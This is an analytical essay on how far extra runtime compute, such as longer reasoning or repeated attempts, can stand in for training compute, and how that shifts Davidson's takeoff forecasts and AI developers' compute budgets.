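Runtime compute may rise less than the number of tokens. Under the Chinchilla rule, a model with a tenth of the training compute has about a third of the parameters, so each token takes about a third of the runtime compute. Fourteen times the tokens would then take four or five times the compute. This adjustment is rough because many recent models are much smaller than the rule recommends. The comparison also mixes models from different companies and years, and a newer model may do better for reasons other than compute.

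Two models that OpenAI released on the same day, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, allow a cleaner comparison. The larger one had nine times the training compute but only 1.4 times as many active parameters, so the two cost nearly the same to run per token. The larger model scored higher at every token budget. It also gained five times as much from each additional token on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, but the smaller model gained more per token on tau2-bench, which simulates customer service. The larger model generally gained more per token on harder tests, so longer reasoning did least to close the gap on the hardest tasks.

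McFadyen and colleagues measured how much models can gain from much larger budgets than testers usually allow. The table gives the average gains for six models released between May 2025 and March 2026.

| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
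| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The small gains on the two software tests mean little, because their usual budgets were already large and were less than doubled. The HealthBench result is more striking, because using over 600 times as many tokens made almost no difference. The gains on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam varied greatly from model to model, and the FrontierMath set had only 12 problems.

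These scores count an attempt as successful if any of its answers was right, even if the model later gave a different one. In real use, someone has to choose an answer. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer, scores fell on most of the tests. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

Telling the models whether each answer was right made repeated tries much more useful on some tests. On Humanity's Last Exam, submitting more answers raised the success rate by 25 percentage points with this feedback and by 9 without it. The difference was small on FrontierMath, where the gains were 7.5 points with feedback and 5.3 without.

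The tests also differed in how much models gained from making ten short attempts instead of one long attempt with the same total budget. On Humanity's Last Exam, splitting the budget raised the chance of at least one right answer from 42 to 61 percent. On FrontierMath, it raised the chance only from 63 to 65 percent, and three of the newest models did worse. Newer models generally gained less from splitting because they could make better use of a long attempt.

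Training and runtime compute are not simply substitutes, because better training lets a model benefit from more thinking. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models stopped improving well before the 10-million-token limit, while most of the later ones were still improving at the limit. A developer who cuts the training run may therefore also lower the amount of runtime compute worth using.

### Reinforcement learning or longer answers?

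Reinforcement learning teaches reasoning models to use long chains of reasoning, so it is hard to tell how much of their improvement comes from the training and how much from the longer answers. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord separates the two by comparing Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic's first reasoning model, with its predecessor. With answers of the same length, the reasoning model did only slightly better. But it could also make good use of answers about 30 times longer, and most of its improvement came from those.

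Ruiloba Portilla reports that on several science and mathematics tests, an ordinary model would need ten times the training compute to match a reasoning model of similar scale. Combined with Ord's figure for output length, this suggests that about 30 times the runtime compute can replace ten times the training compute. The estimate is rough because the two figures come from different tests and some of the gain comes from reinforcement learning rather than longer thinking.

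Ord then compares the gains from reinforcement learning and runtime compute. When OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, in 2024, it published charts of the model's scores on AIME, a mathematics competition for high-school students. Using 100 times as much compute for reinforcement learning raised the score from about 33 to 66 percent. Using 100 times as much runtime compute raised it from about 20 to 80 percent, a gain of nearly twice as many points. Ord estimates that matching this larger gain through reinforcement learning would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute.

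Results for o1's successor, o3, support this. As reinforcement learning increased by four orders of magnitude, the score on a version of AIME rose from about 26 to 88 percent. With about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1, o3 could match o1's scores using about a third of the tokens. GPT-5 has a similar advantage over o3, but this is weaker evidence because Ord infers the amount of reinforcement learning behind GPT-5 from the same pattern.

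Even at this rate, scaling up reinforcement learning added little to total training costs at first, because developers did so little of it. In Ord's illustration, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute takes total training compute from 1.01 to 1.1 times the compute used for pre-training, so total training costs rise by only about 10 percent. By July 2025, xAI was using about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training in Grok 4. From there, another tenfold increase multiplies total training compute by 5.5, and each one after that multiplies it by nearly ten. In November 2025, Ord concluded that most further gains from this kind of training would have to come from longer answers.

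Ord also estimates that it would take a million times more reinforcement learning to match the step from one GPT generation to the next, which took about 100 times more pre-training compute. This figure is shaky because it assumes that 1,000 times the runtime compute is worth 100 times the training compute. Ord credits that rate to Jones as well as to Villalobos and Atkinson, but Jones's measurement gives 225 times rather than 1,000, which would reduce the million to about 50,000. The range in the Forethought essay would put it between 10,000 and 100 million. Even a factor of 10,000 would be far out of reach for a company that already spends as much on reinforcement learning as on pre-training.

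One reply to Ord is that these figures describe the methods of 2024 and 2025. Companies have a strong incentive to find ways for models to learn more from each rollout, and they would do so long before scaling up an inefficient method a millionfold. Ord's charts cannot rule out such improvements, because they cover one company's models and mostly one kind of mathematics problem.

More recent evidence shows that models have kept improving without longer answers. McFadyen and colleagues compared successive generations of models under the same token limits. Newer models could solve more tasks on all six tests, and on four of them they also used fewer tokens for the tasks they could solve. The improvement could have come from pre-training, better data or reinforcement learning, so Ord may still be right about how poorly reinforcement learning scales.

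The table puts the main estimates on a common scale. The last column shows how much runtime compute must rise to make up for a tenfold cut in training compute.

| Source | Method | Rise in runtime compute |
|---|---|---|
| Jones | Tree search in Hex | 15-fold |
| Cobbe and colleagues | 100 solutions and a trained checker | About 4-fold |
| Villalobos and Atkinson | Repeated attempts, AlphaCode | About 30-fold |
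| Villalobos and Atkinson | Repeated attempts, answers cheap to check | 100-fold |
| Ruiloba Portilla | Longer reasoning, science questions | 14-fold in tokens, perhaps 4- or 5-fold in compute |
| Ord | Longer reasoning in place of reinforcement learning | About 3-fold |

Ord's figure is not comparable with the others because it refers to a cut in reinforcement learning alone. The figure from Cobbe and colleagues is low partly because OpenAI trained the largest version of GPT-3 on less than a tenth of the data that the Chinchilla rule recommends, so the extra training compute improved it less than it could have. For pre-training, a factor of 10 to 30 fits most of the evidence, which is between the rates of 10 and 100 implied by Davidson's two examples.

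### Is there a ceiling?

An exchange rate between training compute and runtime compute measured over one or two orders of magnitude (OOMs) may not hold over five. Davidson thought that experiments supported the tradeoff for at least a few OOMs and that theory "seemingly supports being able to do the tradeoff ~indefinitely", according to a passage quoted in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*. The reviewer who wrote that document had built a theoretical model in which the tradeoff stops working after about three OOMs. The reviewer also wanted Davidson to enable the tradeoff by default, because it strongly affects the results and developers would certainly use it.

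Repeated attempts could let runtime compute substitute for training compute indefinitely. If a model has any chance of solving a problem and a perfect checker is available, enough attempts will eventually succeed. But the number of attempts needed can rise very steeply as the model gets worse. In the 20-step task described earlier, a model that gets each step right 90 percent of the time needs about five attempts for an even chance of success. At 50 percent per step, it needs about 700,000. A moderate loss of skill therefore increases the runtime compute needed by five OOMs, unless a checker can catch mistakes along the way.

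The best example of success with a very large amount of runtime compute comes from mathematics. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems with a million-dollar prize, Live Science reported that month in "Why would you ruin your career?" About 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours. The computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force.

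That is 880,000 hours of work, or about a century for one agent working around the clock. If each agent wrote 50 tokens a second, together they would have written about 160 billion tokens, over three million times as many as a 50,000-token chain of reasoning. A model with one trillion active parameters would need about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to write that many tokens, about as much compute as OpenAI used to train GPT-3.

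On these assumptions, OpenAI usefully spent about six OOMs more runtime compute on one problem than an ordinary long answer takes. The proof does not show how much training compute this could replace, because nobody knows how large a training run would produce a model that could find the proof in a single attempt. Live Science also reports a dispute over how much the agents found for themselves. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of Buckmaster's unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If the agents started with a promising method, they had much less searching to do.

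Results are mixed in computer security, which also has tasks with clear signs of success. McFadyen and colleagues used 71 "capture the flag" challenges, which require a model to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. All ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens per attempt. The researchers also used a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, with a limit of 100 million tokens. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 stopped making progress well before the limit, apparently because the remaining steps were beyond its ability. Anthropic's newer Mythos Preview also leveled off, but only after completing most of the steps. Even when success is easy to recognize, extra runtime compute does little for a model that has almost no chance of finding the next step.

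Where success is harder to recognize, the limit comes much sooner. HealthBench scores hardly changed after 16,000 tokens, and in Cobbe and colleagues' experiment, the checker became less useful after 400 solutions. Ruiloba Portilla found that scores leveled off in every half-year period in the data, although on most tests newer models could use more tokens before their scores leveled off. Epoch AI's *Train Once, Deploy Many* says that the trade between training and runtime compute works only within a limited range, often a few orders of magnitude.

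The reviewer's limit of three orders of magnitude is therefore plausible even for tasks with a reliable checker, and for many other tasks the limit is probably one or two. Davidson's idea that runtime compute can replace training compute almost without limit fits best where a computer can check each step and the model has a reasonable chance of getting each one right, as in formal mathematics and some programming. Software research includes much work of this kind. Full automation of the economy also requires automating tasks such as advising a client or managing a long project, where it may take months to find out whether an answer was good. Longer thinking could therefore bring forward the automation of AI research more than that of other work.

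## What happens to Davidson's forecast when runtime compute can replace training compute?

In the standard version of the Full Takeoff Model, an AI trained with 10³⁵ FLOP cannot do a task that requires 10³⁶ FLOP of training, even if the world has enough chips to run a trillion copies of it. The optional trade-off setting lets extra runtime compute make up for some of the missing training compute, which moves Davidson's best-guess date for full automation about five years earlier.

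### The rule and its cap

The setting lets AI automate a task after a training run that is too small, as long as there is enough extra runtime compute to make up for the shortfall. If the run is s times too small, the rule can be written as:

Runtime requirement with the trade = normal runtime requirement × sˣ

The exponent x measures how much more runtime compute is needed to make up for a cut in training compute. It is 1 if a tenfold cut requires 10 times as much runtime compute, and 2 if it requires 100 times as much. Automating a task still requires enough chips to replace everyone who does it, and each AI worker needs more chips with this substitution.

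The cap is the largest value of s that the model allows. With a cap of two OOMs, a task that normally requires a training run of 10³⁶ FLOP can be done with a run of 10³⁴ but no smaller, however many chips are available. Davidson guesses that the trade could save one to three OOMs, and possibly more, which puts the run needed for full automation between 10³³ and 10³⁵ FLOP.

Without a cap, the formula gives absurd results. GPT-3's training run was about 12.5 OOMs smaller than Davidson's requirement for the hardest tasks. With x equal to 1, the formula implies that GPT-3 could do any cognitive job if each AI worker had about 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP/s. But GPT-3 probably couldn't run a company or design a chip with any amount of runtime compute.

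### Davidson's example

Suppose a developer completes a training run of 10³⁴ FLOP, but AI that can do every cognitive task requires a run of 10³⁶ FLOP. If the smaller run took about four months, the chips used for it could run 100 billion copies of the stronger AI. Davidson suggests that the weaker AI, running on all these chips, might do as much work as one billion copies of the stronger one. The developer would then be using 100 times as much runtime compute per unit of output to make up for using one hundredth of the training compute.

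Elsewhere in the same summary, Davidson imagines a training run that is 10 times too small and an AI that thinks for 100 times as long to compensate. This looks like a much worse rate, since a 100-fold cut in training compute would then take 10,000 times as much thinking.

The two examples are closer than they look, because thinking time is not the same as runtime compute. Under the Chinchilla rule, the smaller model uses only about a third as much compute per token, so thinking for 100 times as long takes about 32 times as much compute. That is close to the upper end of the 10 to 30 range that fits most of the measurements.

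The table applies three exchange rates to Davidson's central case. It shows how many AI workers the training chips could run on the hardest tasks after training runs of different sizes, if each run lasts 10⁷ seconds and an AI worker normally needs 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. The first and last rates are also the ends of Forethought's range.

| Training run (FLOP) | 10-fold rise in runtime compute per tenfold cut | 32-fold rise | 100-fold rise |
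|---|---|---|---|
| 10³⁶ | 10 trillion | 10 trillion | 10 trillion |
| 10³⁵ | 100 billion | 32 billion | 10 billion |
| 10³⁴ | 1 billion | 100 million | 10 million |
| 10³³ | 10 million | 320,000 | 10,000 |

The number of AI workers falls quickly because a smaller training run uses fewer chips and also produces an AI that needs more compute for the same work. In Davidson's example, there are 100 times fewer chips and each worker needs 100 times as much compute, so there are 10,000 times fewer workers.

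Suppose that replacing everyone in the world economy takes three billion AI workers. The training run could then be about 60 times smaller than the normal requirement at the most favorable rate, and about 15 times smaller at the least favorable. That is a saving of 1.2 to 1.8 orders of magnitude, in the lower half of Davidson's range. Chips outside the training run would help a little, since three times as many chips would let the run shrink by a further factor of 1.4 to 1.7.

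The trade also means that full automation can arrive when there are barely enough AI workers to do all the work. Without the trade, the first AI that can do every task arrives with enough compute for more than 1,000 AI workers per person. The scarcity would not last long, because the table also applies in reverse, with each tenfold increase in training compute multiplying the number of workers by 100 to 1,000.

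### Why software research comes first

The fewer people AI has to replace, the smaller the training run can be. If a developer uses 10 percent of its training chips to replace the 20,000 or so people who work on AI software, the run could be about 7,000 times smaller than otherwise required at the most favorable rate in the table, and about 370 times smaller at the least favorable. That is a reduction in training compute of 2.6 to 3.8 OOMs, compared with 1.2 to 1.8 for the whole economy.

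At most of these rates, software research would reach a cap of three OOMs before it ran out of chips. This is less likely in the simulation because it starts with 1.6 million software researchers to replace, so the supply of chips limits the saving to between 1.9 and 2.9 OOMs.

AI could therefore replace AI researchers after a training run far too small to replace everyone else. Davidson's model already assumes slightly lower training requirements for research tasks than for other work, and replacing training compute with runtime compute widens that gap. Automating research early then brings forward the automation of other jobs.

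### Was the setting on in the published results?

The setting was off by default when the reviewer wrote *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*. The reviewer classed this as a high-severity problem because the results were so sensitive to the setting. Leaving the setting off amounts to assuming that companies with a huge surplus of runtime compute would never use it to improve their AIs' work.

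Davidson's published summary does not say directly whether the setting was on, but the wording suggests it was on for the 10,000 random simulations and off for the best-guess case. The median date in the simulations is 2043, ten years earlier than in Cotra's report, even though both use the same distribution of training requirements. Davidson lists using "enormous amounts of runtime compute" among the reasons for the difference, so the simulations must have allowed runtime compute to replace training compute.

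Davidson's best-guess case gives a date of 2044. Davidson says best-guess dates become about five years earlier "when this dynamic is included", which implies that the 2044 date doesn't account for runtime compute replacing training compute. Including it would make the best-guess date about 2039.

If this reading is right, the two dates are not directly comparable even though they are only a year apart, because only one of them includes an effect that shifts the date by several years. The median date of 2045 in *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* does not show whether the reading is right, because different parameter values could explain the extra two years.

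### Earlier dates, but a similar takeoff

The five-year saving is in the date of full automation, and another of Davidson's results suggests that its size is reasonable. Lowering the training requirement from 10³⁶ to 10³³ FLOP and the effective FLOP gap from four OOMs to three moves the best-guess date from 2044 to 2038. That is about two years per OOM of the training requirement, so five years corresponds to about 2.5 OOMs, within Davidson's range of one to three.

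Most of the five years probably come from automating the easier tasks sooner. In the median simulation, one year before full automation, software efficiency doubles every 0.2 years and computation per dollar doubles every 0.3 years. Together they raise effective compute by about 2.5 OOMs a year, so skipping the last two OOMs would save less than a year. Ten years before full automation, each takes about three years to double, and together they add only 0.2 OOMs a year. Growth in spending speeds this up, but skipping an OOM at that stage still saves much more time than skipping one at the end. Replacing training compute with runtime compute also lets AI take over some research tasks earlier, which starts the feedback loops sooner.

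The same saving in OOMs brings the forecast forward by less time if effective compute grows faster than Davidson expected. At the recent rate of roughly tenfold a year, one to three OOMs take about one to three years, even before AI speeds up research. *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*, a later forum post about the shift toward longer reasoning, gives a similarly modest estimate, with the forecast for human-level AI largely unchanged, though perhaps a year closer.

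Replacing training compute with runtime compute can bring full automation sooner without necessarily shortening takeoff, because it can move the start of takeoff as well as the end. Suppose it cuts the training requirement by two OOMs for every task. AI can then do 20 percent of tasks after a training run of 10³⁰ FLOP instead of 10³², and all of them after 10³⁴ instead of 10³⁶. The gap between the two milestones is still four OOMs.

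Takeoff could still become somewhat shorter, because it would start when the largest training run used a smaller share of the world's chips, leaving more room to scale up quickly. Davidson simulated training requirements that were lower for other reasons. Lowering the median requirement from 10³⁶ to 10³¹ FLOP brings the median date forward by almost ten years, from 2043 to 2034, but shortens the median takeoff by only 1.2 years. Some of that shortening comes from a smaller FLOP gap, and replacing training compute with runtime compute may not shrink the gap.

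Davidson ranks the limit on how much runtime compute can replace training compute last among the seven parameters that matter most for takeoff speed. The median takeoff in the simulations is two years shorter than in the best-guess case, and Davidson attributes about one year of that to a smaller FLOP gap and about one to easier automation of research. If the simulations allowed runtime compute to replace training compute and the best-guess case did not, the substitution cannot have shortened takeoff by much.

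Davidson's ranking comes from varying one parameter at a time while holding the others fixed, which the reviewer warned can mislead when the effect of one parameter depends on another. For example, the runtime requirement hardly matters when the trade is off. When the trade is on, it affects the surplus of runtime compute, which determines how much smaller the training run can be. If each AI worker needed 100 times as much compute to run, the largest possible cut in training compute for the whole economy would fall from 60-fold to about 6-fold at the most favorable rate.

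### Can numbers make up for missing ability?

Many copies of a weaker model can also run on the chips that trained it. Lukas Finnveden stated the implication in the title of a 2023 post, *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs*. On Davidson's numbers, the world could have tens of billions of copies of an AI trained with 1% of the required compute before it had any AI trained with the full amount.

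Specialized AIs can be useful even if runtime compute can't replace training compute. Davidson writes that AI able to do every cognitive task could consist of many narrow systems working together, and that the model fits this picture better than a single general system. A narrow AI can automate its task if it meets the training requirement for that task. An AI that falls short of the requirement can automate the task only if running more copies or thinking longer makes up for its lack of ability.

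Among people, greater numbers often fail to make up for less individual ability. In 1999, Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, beat a team of thousands of players who voted on each move. A hundred average mathematicians may never find a proof that one exceptional mathematician would, even with unlimited time, if none of them can think of the key idea. If AI has the same problem with a task, no amount of runtime compute will compensate for a smaller training run.

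The comparison is imperfect because a vote is a poor way to combine people's work, and AI copies can do better than voting where a reliable checker exists. Even then, at least one copy needs a realistic chance of producing the right answer.

Runtime compute is also likely to be the worst substitute for training compute on the tasks that AI automates last, because longer reasoning did least to close the gap between smaller and larger models on the hardest tests in Ruiloba Portilla's comparison. Full automation depends on the hardest task, so its training requirement could stay the same even if the substitution works well on most tasks.

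A single cap for all tasks hides this possibility. Suppose the trade saves two OOMs of training compute in software research and on the easiest 20 percent of other work, but nothing on the hardest tasks. Full automation would still require a training run of 10³⁶ FLOP. It would come sooner because AI would speed up the research needed to make that run possible, but the gap in training requirements between 20 percent and full automation would grow from four OOMs to six. Takeoff could then last longer but still end sooner.

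The reviewer raised the opposite possibility, that a new way of using runtime compute could produce a sudden jump in ability. The reviewer thought chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out its reasoning, was a change in kind that a multiplier on effective compute could not capture. In the trade-off setting, a discovery like this would suddenly raise the cap, and many existing models could then do tasks they could not do the day before, with no new training run. Davidson's model cannot represent this because the cap stays fixed throughout each simulation.

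Even where runtime compute can replace training compute, doing so uses up the surplus of AI workers that makes the trade possible. *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* predicts that the most capable models will cost about 1,000 times more to deploy than previously expected, which would leave less compute for extra copies. In Davidson's central case, a 1,000-fold rise in runtime compute per worker would reduce 10 trillion AI workers to 10 billion, still more than the world's population. With a training requirement of 10³² FLOP, it would reduce one billion to one million. A million AI workers could not replace the world's workforce, but a tenth of them would still be five times the 20,000 people Davidson estimates work on AI software.

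## Can training and runtime compute still be counted separately when models reason?

Davidson's division of compute assumes that a forecaster can label each chip-hour as either training a model or running one. It also assumes that training compute alone determines what an AI can do, while runtime compute determines only how many AI workers can do it. Reasoning models cast doubt on both assumptions, but better accounting could fix the first without making the second true.

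### Running a model in order to train one

In reinforcement learning, a model with N parameters uses about 2N FLOP to generate each token of a rollout and about 6N to train on it. Generation accounts for a quarter of the FLOP if the model trains once on every rollout, and 57 percent if three in four rollouts go unused, perhaps because the problems were too easy to be useful.

Generating rollouts takes a larger share of chip time than of FLOP, because chips run models less efficiently than they train them. If chips reach 10 percent of their peak speed while generating rollouts and 30 percent while training on them, generation takes half the time when no rollouts are discarded and 80 percent when three in four are.

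Estimates of this inefficiency vary widely. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume that chips reach 5 to 20 percent of peak speed in reinforcement learning, but their appendix gives 1 to 10 percent. They assume 15 to 35 percent for pre-training. Using the geometric midpoint of each range, a FLOP of reinforcement learning costs about twice as much as a FLOP of pre-training under the first assumption and about seven times as much under the second.

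Models also write training text, called synthetic data. Denain and Wu count this work as research and development, not as part of the final training run. Two models with the same official training compute may therefore have taken very different amounts of compute to develop.

Distillation trains one model on the answers of another, and it can shorten reasoning. For example, a model might reason for 50,000 tokens per problem, and training on its solutions could then teach the same model or a smaller one to answer in 1,000. For a model with 70 billion parameters, generating ten million long solutions takes about 7 × 10²² FLOP. Each quick answer afterward saves nearly as much compute as one long solution used, so the savings match the initial compute after about ten million answers. A product with a billion users could reach that number within a day. This calculation assumes that the quick answers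 are as good as the slow ones, which is most likely for problems similar to those in the training data.

A company can also distill another company's model. According to Denain and Wu, Anthropic has disclosed that the Chinese company MiniMax collected over 13 million exchanges with Claude. The computation that produced Claude's responses was runtime compute for Anthropic and an input to training for MiniMax. If the exchanges averaged 10,000 tokens, they totaled about 130 billion tokens, or about 1 percent of a ten-trillion-token pre-training set.

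Most of these cases become easier to classify by what the computation is for.

| Use | What the chips do | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Train | A better model |
| Rollouts | Run | A better model |
| Synthetic data and distillation | Run, then train | A better model |
| Experiments | Both | Knowledge for later models |
| AI agents doing research | Run | Knowledge for later models |
| Serving users | Run | Work for users |

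The compute used by AI agents that do research is still hard to classify. Davidson's model counts it as runtime compute because it treats the agents as AI workers, but a company would naturally record it under research and development. As developers hand more of their research to AI, the two methods will classify more compute differently.

### How developers divide their compute

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024 and $1.8 billion on compute for serving users. Final training runs for released models, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, accounted for about a tenth of the research and development spending. About 7 percent of OpenAI's total compute spending therefore went to final training runs, 67 percent to other research and development, and 26 percent to serving users.

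The estimate draws on documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so the last quarter is a projection. The documents gave $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years and doubled the research figure. Assuming three years instead would raise the research and development share only from 74 to 77 percent. The $1.8 billion probably excludes what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models in its own products.

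Final training runs were also a minority of research compute spending at two smaller companies that published accounts when they went public in January 2026. Denain and Wu put the share at 12.3 percent for Z.ai and 22.6 percent for MiniMax. They suggest that a company behind the frontier can copy what works and skip some experiments, which would explain MiniMax's higher share but not Z.ai's. MiniMax's figure depends heavily on a rough estimate for one video model, and falls to 12.2 percent without that model family. All these figures are shares of spending, and the final runs' share of FLOP is probably higher because chips sit idle more often during experiments.

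By 2025, serving users had grown to about half of OpenAI's compute, roughly matching research and development. Epoch AI put OpenAI's projected research and development compute for that year at about $9 billion. It also reported that OpenAI's planned $50 billion of compute spending in 2026 is roughly triple the 2025 budget, which implies a 2025 total of about $17 billion, consistent with an even split.

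Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's compute spending in 2025 was $4.1 billion for research and development and $2.7 billion for serving users, a split of 60 to 40. The serving figure is inferred from a reported profit margin, before research costs, of 40 percent on $4.5 billion of revenue. Anthropic's later accounts support the total of $6.8 billion. They show $4.4 billion of compute and infrastructure spending in the first nine months of 2025, which leaves $2.4 billion for the last quarter, slightly more than in the third quarter.

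The newest figures are larger but less informative. Sacra reports that Anthropic spent $18.8 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2026, and that this covers more than serving customers. In *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, Strauss and O'Reilly (2026) criticize Anthropic for not disclosing how many tokens its models process or what each costs, so outsiders cannot work out the share spent on serving customers.

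Anthropic's spending on compute to serve customers must have fallen below the 60 cents per dollar of revenue estimated for 2025. At the 2025 rate, its $33.2 billion of revenue would have required $19.9 billion of compute, more than it spent on compute for all purposes.

These figures matter for forecasts because a developer can change how it divides its compute. If OpenAI had put its entire 2024 compute budget into final training runs, it could have spent about 14 times as much on them, but it would have lost its income from users and the experiments that improve its algorithms.

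However, not all chips can be switched freely between uses. Forlini (2026) describes in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* how Anthropic has built software that assigns work to several kinds of chips across its cloud suppliers. But over 40 percent of Anthropic's revenue comes through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Epoch AI warns in its *AI Chip Users Documentation* that a developer may lack control over compute in its partners' clouds and be unable to switch it to research.

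Anthropic has also paid heavily to avoid a shortage. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that $5.0 billion of the company's $9.9 billion compute bill in the third quarter of 2026 went to short-term contracts, at prices well above those of its long-term contracts. Anthropic says it buys short-term compute when demand is high. It probably chose to pay more rather than take that many chips away from research.

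### What does it mean that AI can perform a task?

Even if training and runtime compute could be counted perfectly, we couldn't tell what a model trained with a given amount of compute can do without also specifying its runtime budget. In Ruiloba Portilla's comparison, whether a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP could score 70 percent on graduate-level science questions depended on how many tokens it could write.

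This matters for policy as well as forecasting. Ruiloba Portilla examines a proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, to prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Such a limit works only if training compute is a good guide to a model's ability. The proposal also sets a separate, stricter limit of 10²³ FLOP for post-training, the stage that includes reinforcement learning.

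OpenAI's models show that training compute has become a weaker predictor of capability. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, yet GPT-5 was more capable. Davidson's approach could still account for this, because it measures training requirements in effective compute, which includes improvements in training methods. If OpenAI's methods had improved enough, GPT-5 had more effective training compute despite the smaller run. But GPT-5 also reasons before it answers, and a forecaster who attributes the whole improvement to training will overestimate how good its quick answers are.

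Davidson's definition of takeoff implicitly sets a budget because it counts only tasks that AI could automate profitably, which means AI must cost less than the person it replaces.

That budget can be large. Denain and Wu assume that an hour on one chip costs $1.50 to $3. At $2, an hour's wages for someone who earns $50 an hour would buy 25 chip-hours. If the chips run at 10 percent of peak speed, that is about 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, enough for a model with 100 billion active parameters to write 45 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues allowed fewer tokens than that per attempt on most of their tests, so even those unusually large budgets could cost less than an hour's wages. The calculation leaves out the developer's profit and the extra compute needed for attention over long texts, which could make the budget several times smaller.

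A budget based on wages also makes ability depend on prices. For a worker who earns $5 an hour, the limit is 4.5 million tokens, so the same model might be able to replace a worker in one country but not in another. If chips became scarce and their price doubled, AI would, in this sense, no longer be able to do some tasks.

### The best way to divide a budget

If performance depends on both kinds of compute, a developer has to decide how much of each to buy. Suppose performance rises with the logarithm of each:

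Performance = ln T + a × ln I

T is training compute, I is runtime compute per task, and a measures how much a proportional increase in runtime compute helps compared with the same increase in training compute. A developer whose model will do n tasks has a total compute budget of T + nI.

At the best division, moving one more FLOP between the two uses makes no difference. An extra FLOP of training raises performance by 1/T. Taking that FLOP away from n tasks lowers it by a/(nI). Setting these equal gives nI = aT, so the shares of the budget are:

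Training share = 1 / (1 + a)

Running share = a / (1 + a)

If a is 1, the developer should split the budget equally. If a is 0.5, two thirds should go to training.

The number of tasks doesn't affect the shares of total cost that go to training and runtime, although it still affects the model. Suppose demand grows 100-fold, a is 1, and the developer wants to keep the same performance. The cheapest way to do this is to use ten times as much training compute and a tenth as much runtime compute per task. Training costs and total running costs then both rise tenfold, so their shares stay equal.

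Ege Erdil reached the same result in a 2024 Epoch AI article, *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*. In Erdil's notation, β orders of magnitude of training compute can replace α orders of magnitude of runtime compute, so the training share is α/(α + β) and a equals β/α. Erdil's example is a developer that uses 1 zettaFLOP (10²¹ FLOP) for training and 100 for running its model. If one order of magnitude of training compute can replace one of runtime compute, the developer could use 10 for each and get the same performance for 20 zettaFLOP instead of 101.

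Erdil also offered a rough check. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that the company generated about 100 billion tokens a day, or 36 trillion a year. A model of the time trained on about ten trillion tokens, and each took three times as much compute as a token generated at runtime. Training therefore took as much compute as generating about 30 trillion tokens, which is close to the yearly total.

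The formula gives the best split between training and runtime compute from the exchange rates measured for reasoning, search and repeated attempts. If a tenfold cut in training compute requires a tenfold rise in runtime compute, runtime's share should be 50 percent. If it requires a 30-fold rise, the share should be 40 percent. A developer's actual split also implies an exchange rate, provided that split is the best one.

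| Spending compared | Share on running | Implied rise in runtime compute per tenfold cut in training |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI 2024, final training runs and serving users | 79% | About 2-fold |
| OpenAI 2024, all research and development and serving users | 26% | About 600-fold |
| Anthropic 2025, all research and development and serving users | 40% | About 33-fold |
| OpenAI 2025, all research and development and serving users | About 50% | About 10-fold |

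The 2025 figures are close to the measured range of 10 to 30, but this only weakly supports the theory. The implied rates in the two rows for 2024 differ by a factor of 300 only because one row counts experiments as training and the other does not. Experiments also benefit later models, so counting them all toward the year's products makes little sense. And the amount spent on users depends on how many of them pay, which no developer can predict accurately.

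Developers also lose little by missing the best split. In another of Erdil's examples, offsetting a tenfold cut in training compute takes a 100-fold rise in runtime compute, so training should get two thirds of the budget. A developer that splits 300 zettaFLOP equally could get the same performance with about 283, only 6 percent less. Because the loss is so small, companies could be far from the best split without noticing.

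Erdil's broader conclusion is less sensitive to this uncertainty. Training and runtime compute would differ by more than a factor of ten only if a were below 0.1 or above 10, and the measured exchange rates are far from both values. The conclusion could still fail if a developer has already reduced its model's compute per query as far as extra training allows. Total runtime compute would then grow with demand and could far exceed training compute.

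### Does the extra runtime compute go into deployment or training?

Ord distinguishes between runtime compute that improves a model's work for users and runtime compute that developers spend during training. The same long reasoning affects the pace of progress differently in these two cases.

A deployed model has to use compute for reasoning again on every task. If the first AI that can do a scientist's job has to reason at great length, its developer can run only a few copies, and Ord expects the first human-level systems to have less impact as a result. Automation would then lag behind the ability until developers have more chips or reasoning takes less compute.

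Tasks that need too much runtime compute to be worth automating may not stay that way for long. In a reply to Ord, Epoch AI accepts that users pay for runtime compute every time they use a model, but notes that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls rapidly. If it fell tenfold a year, a task that cost 1,000 times too much to automate would become affordable in three years. New, harder tasks at the edge of AI's ability would still be expensive.

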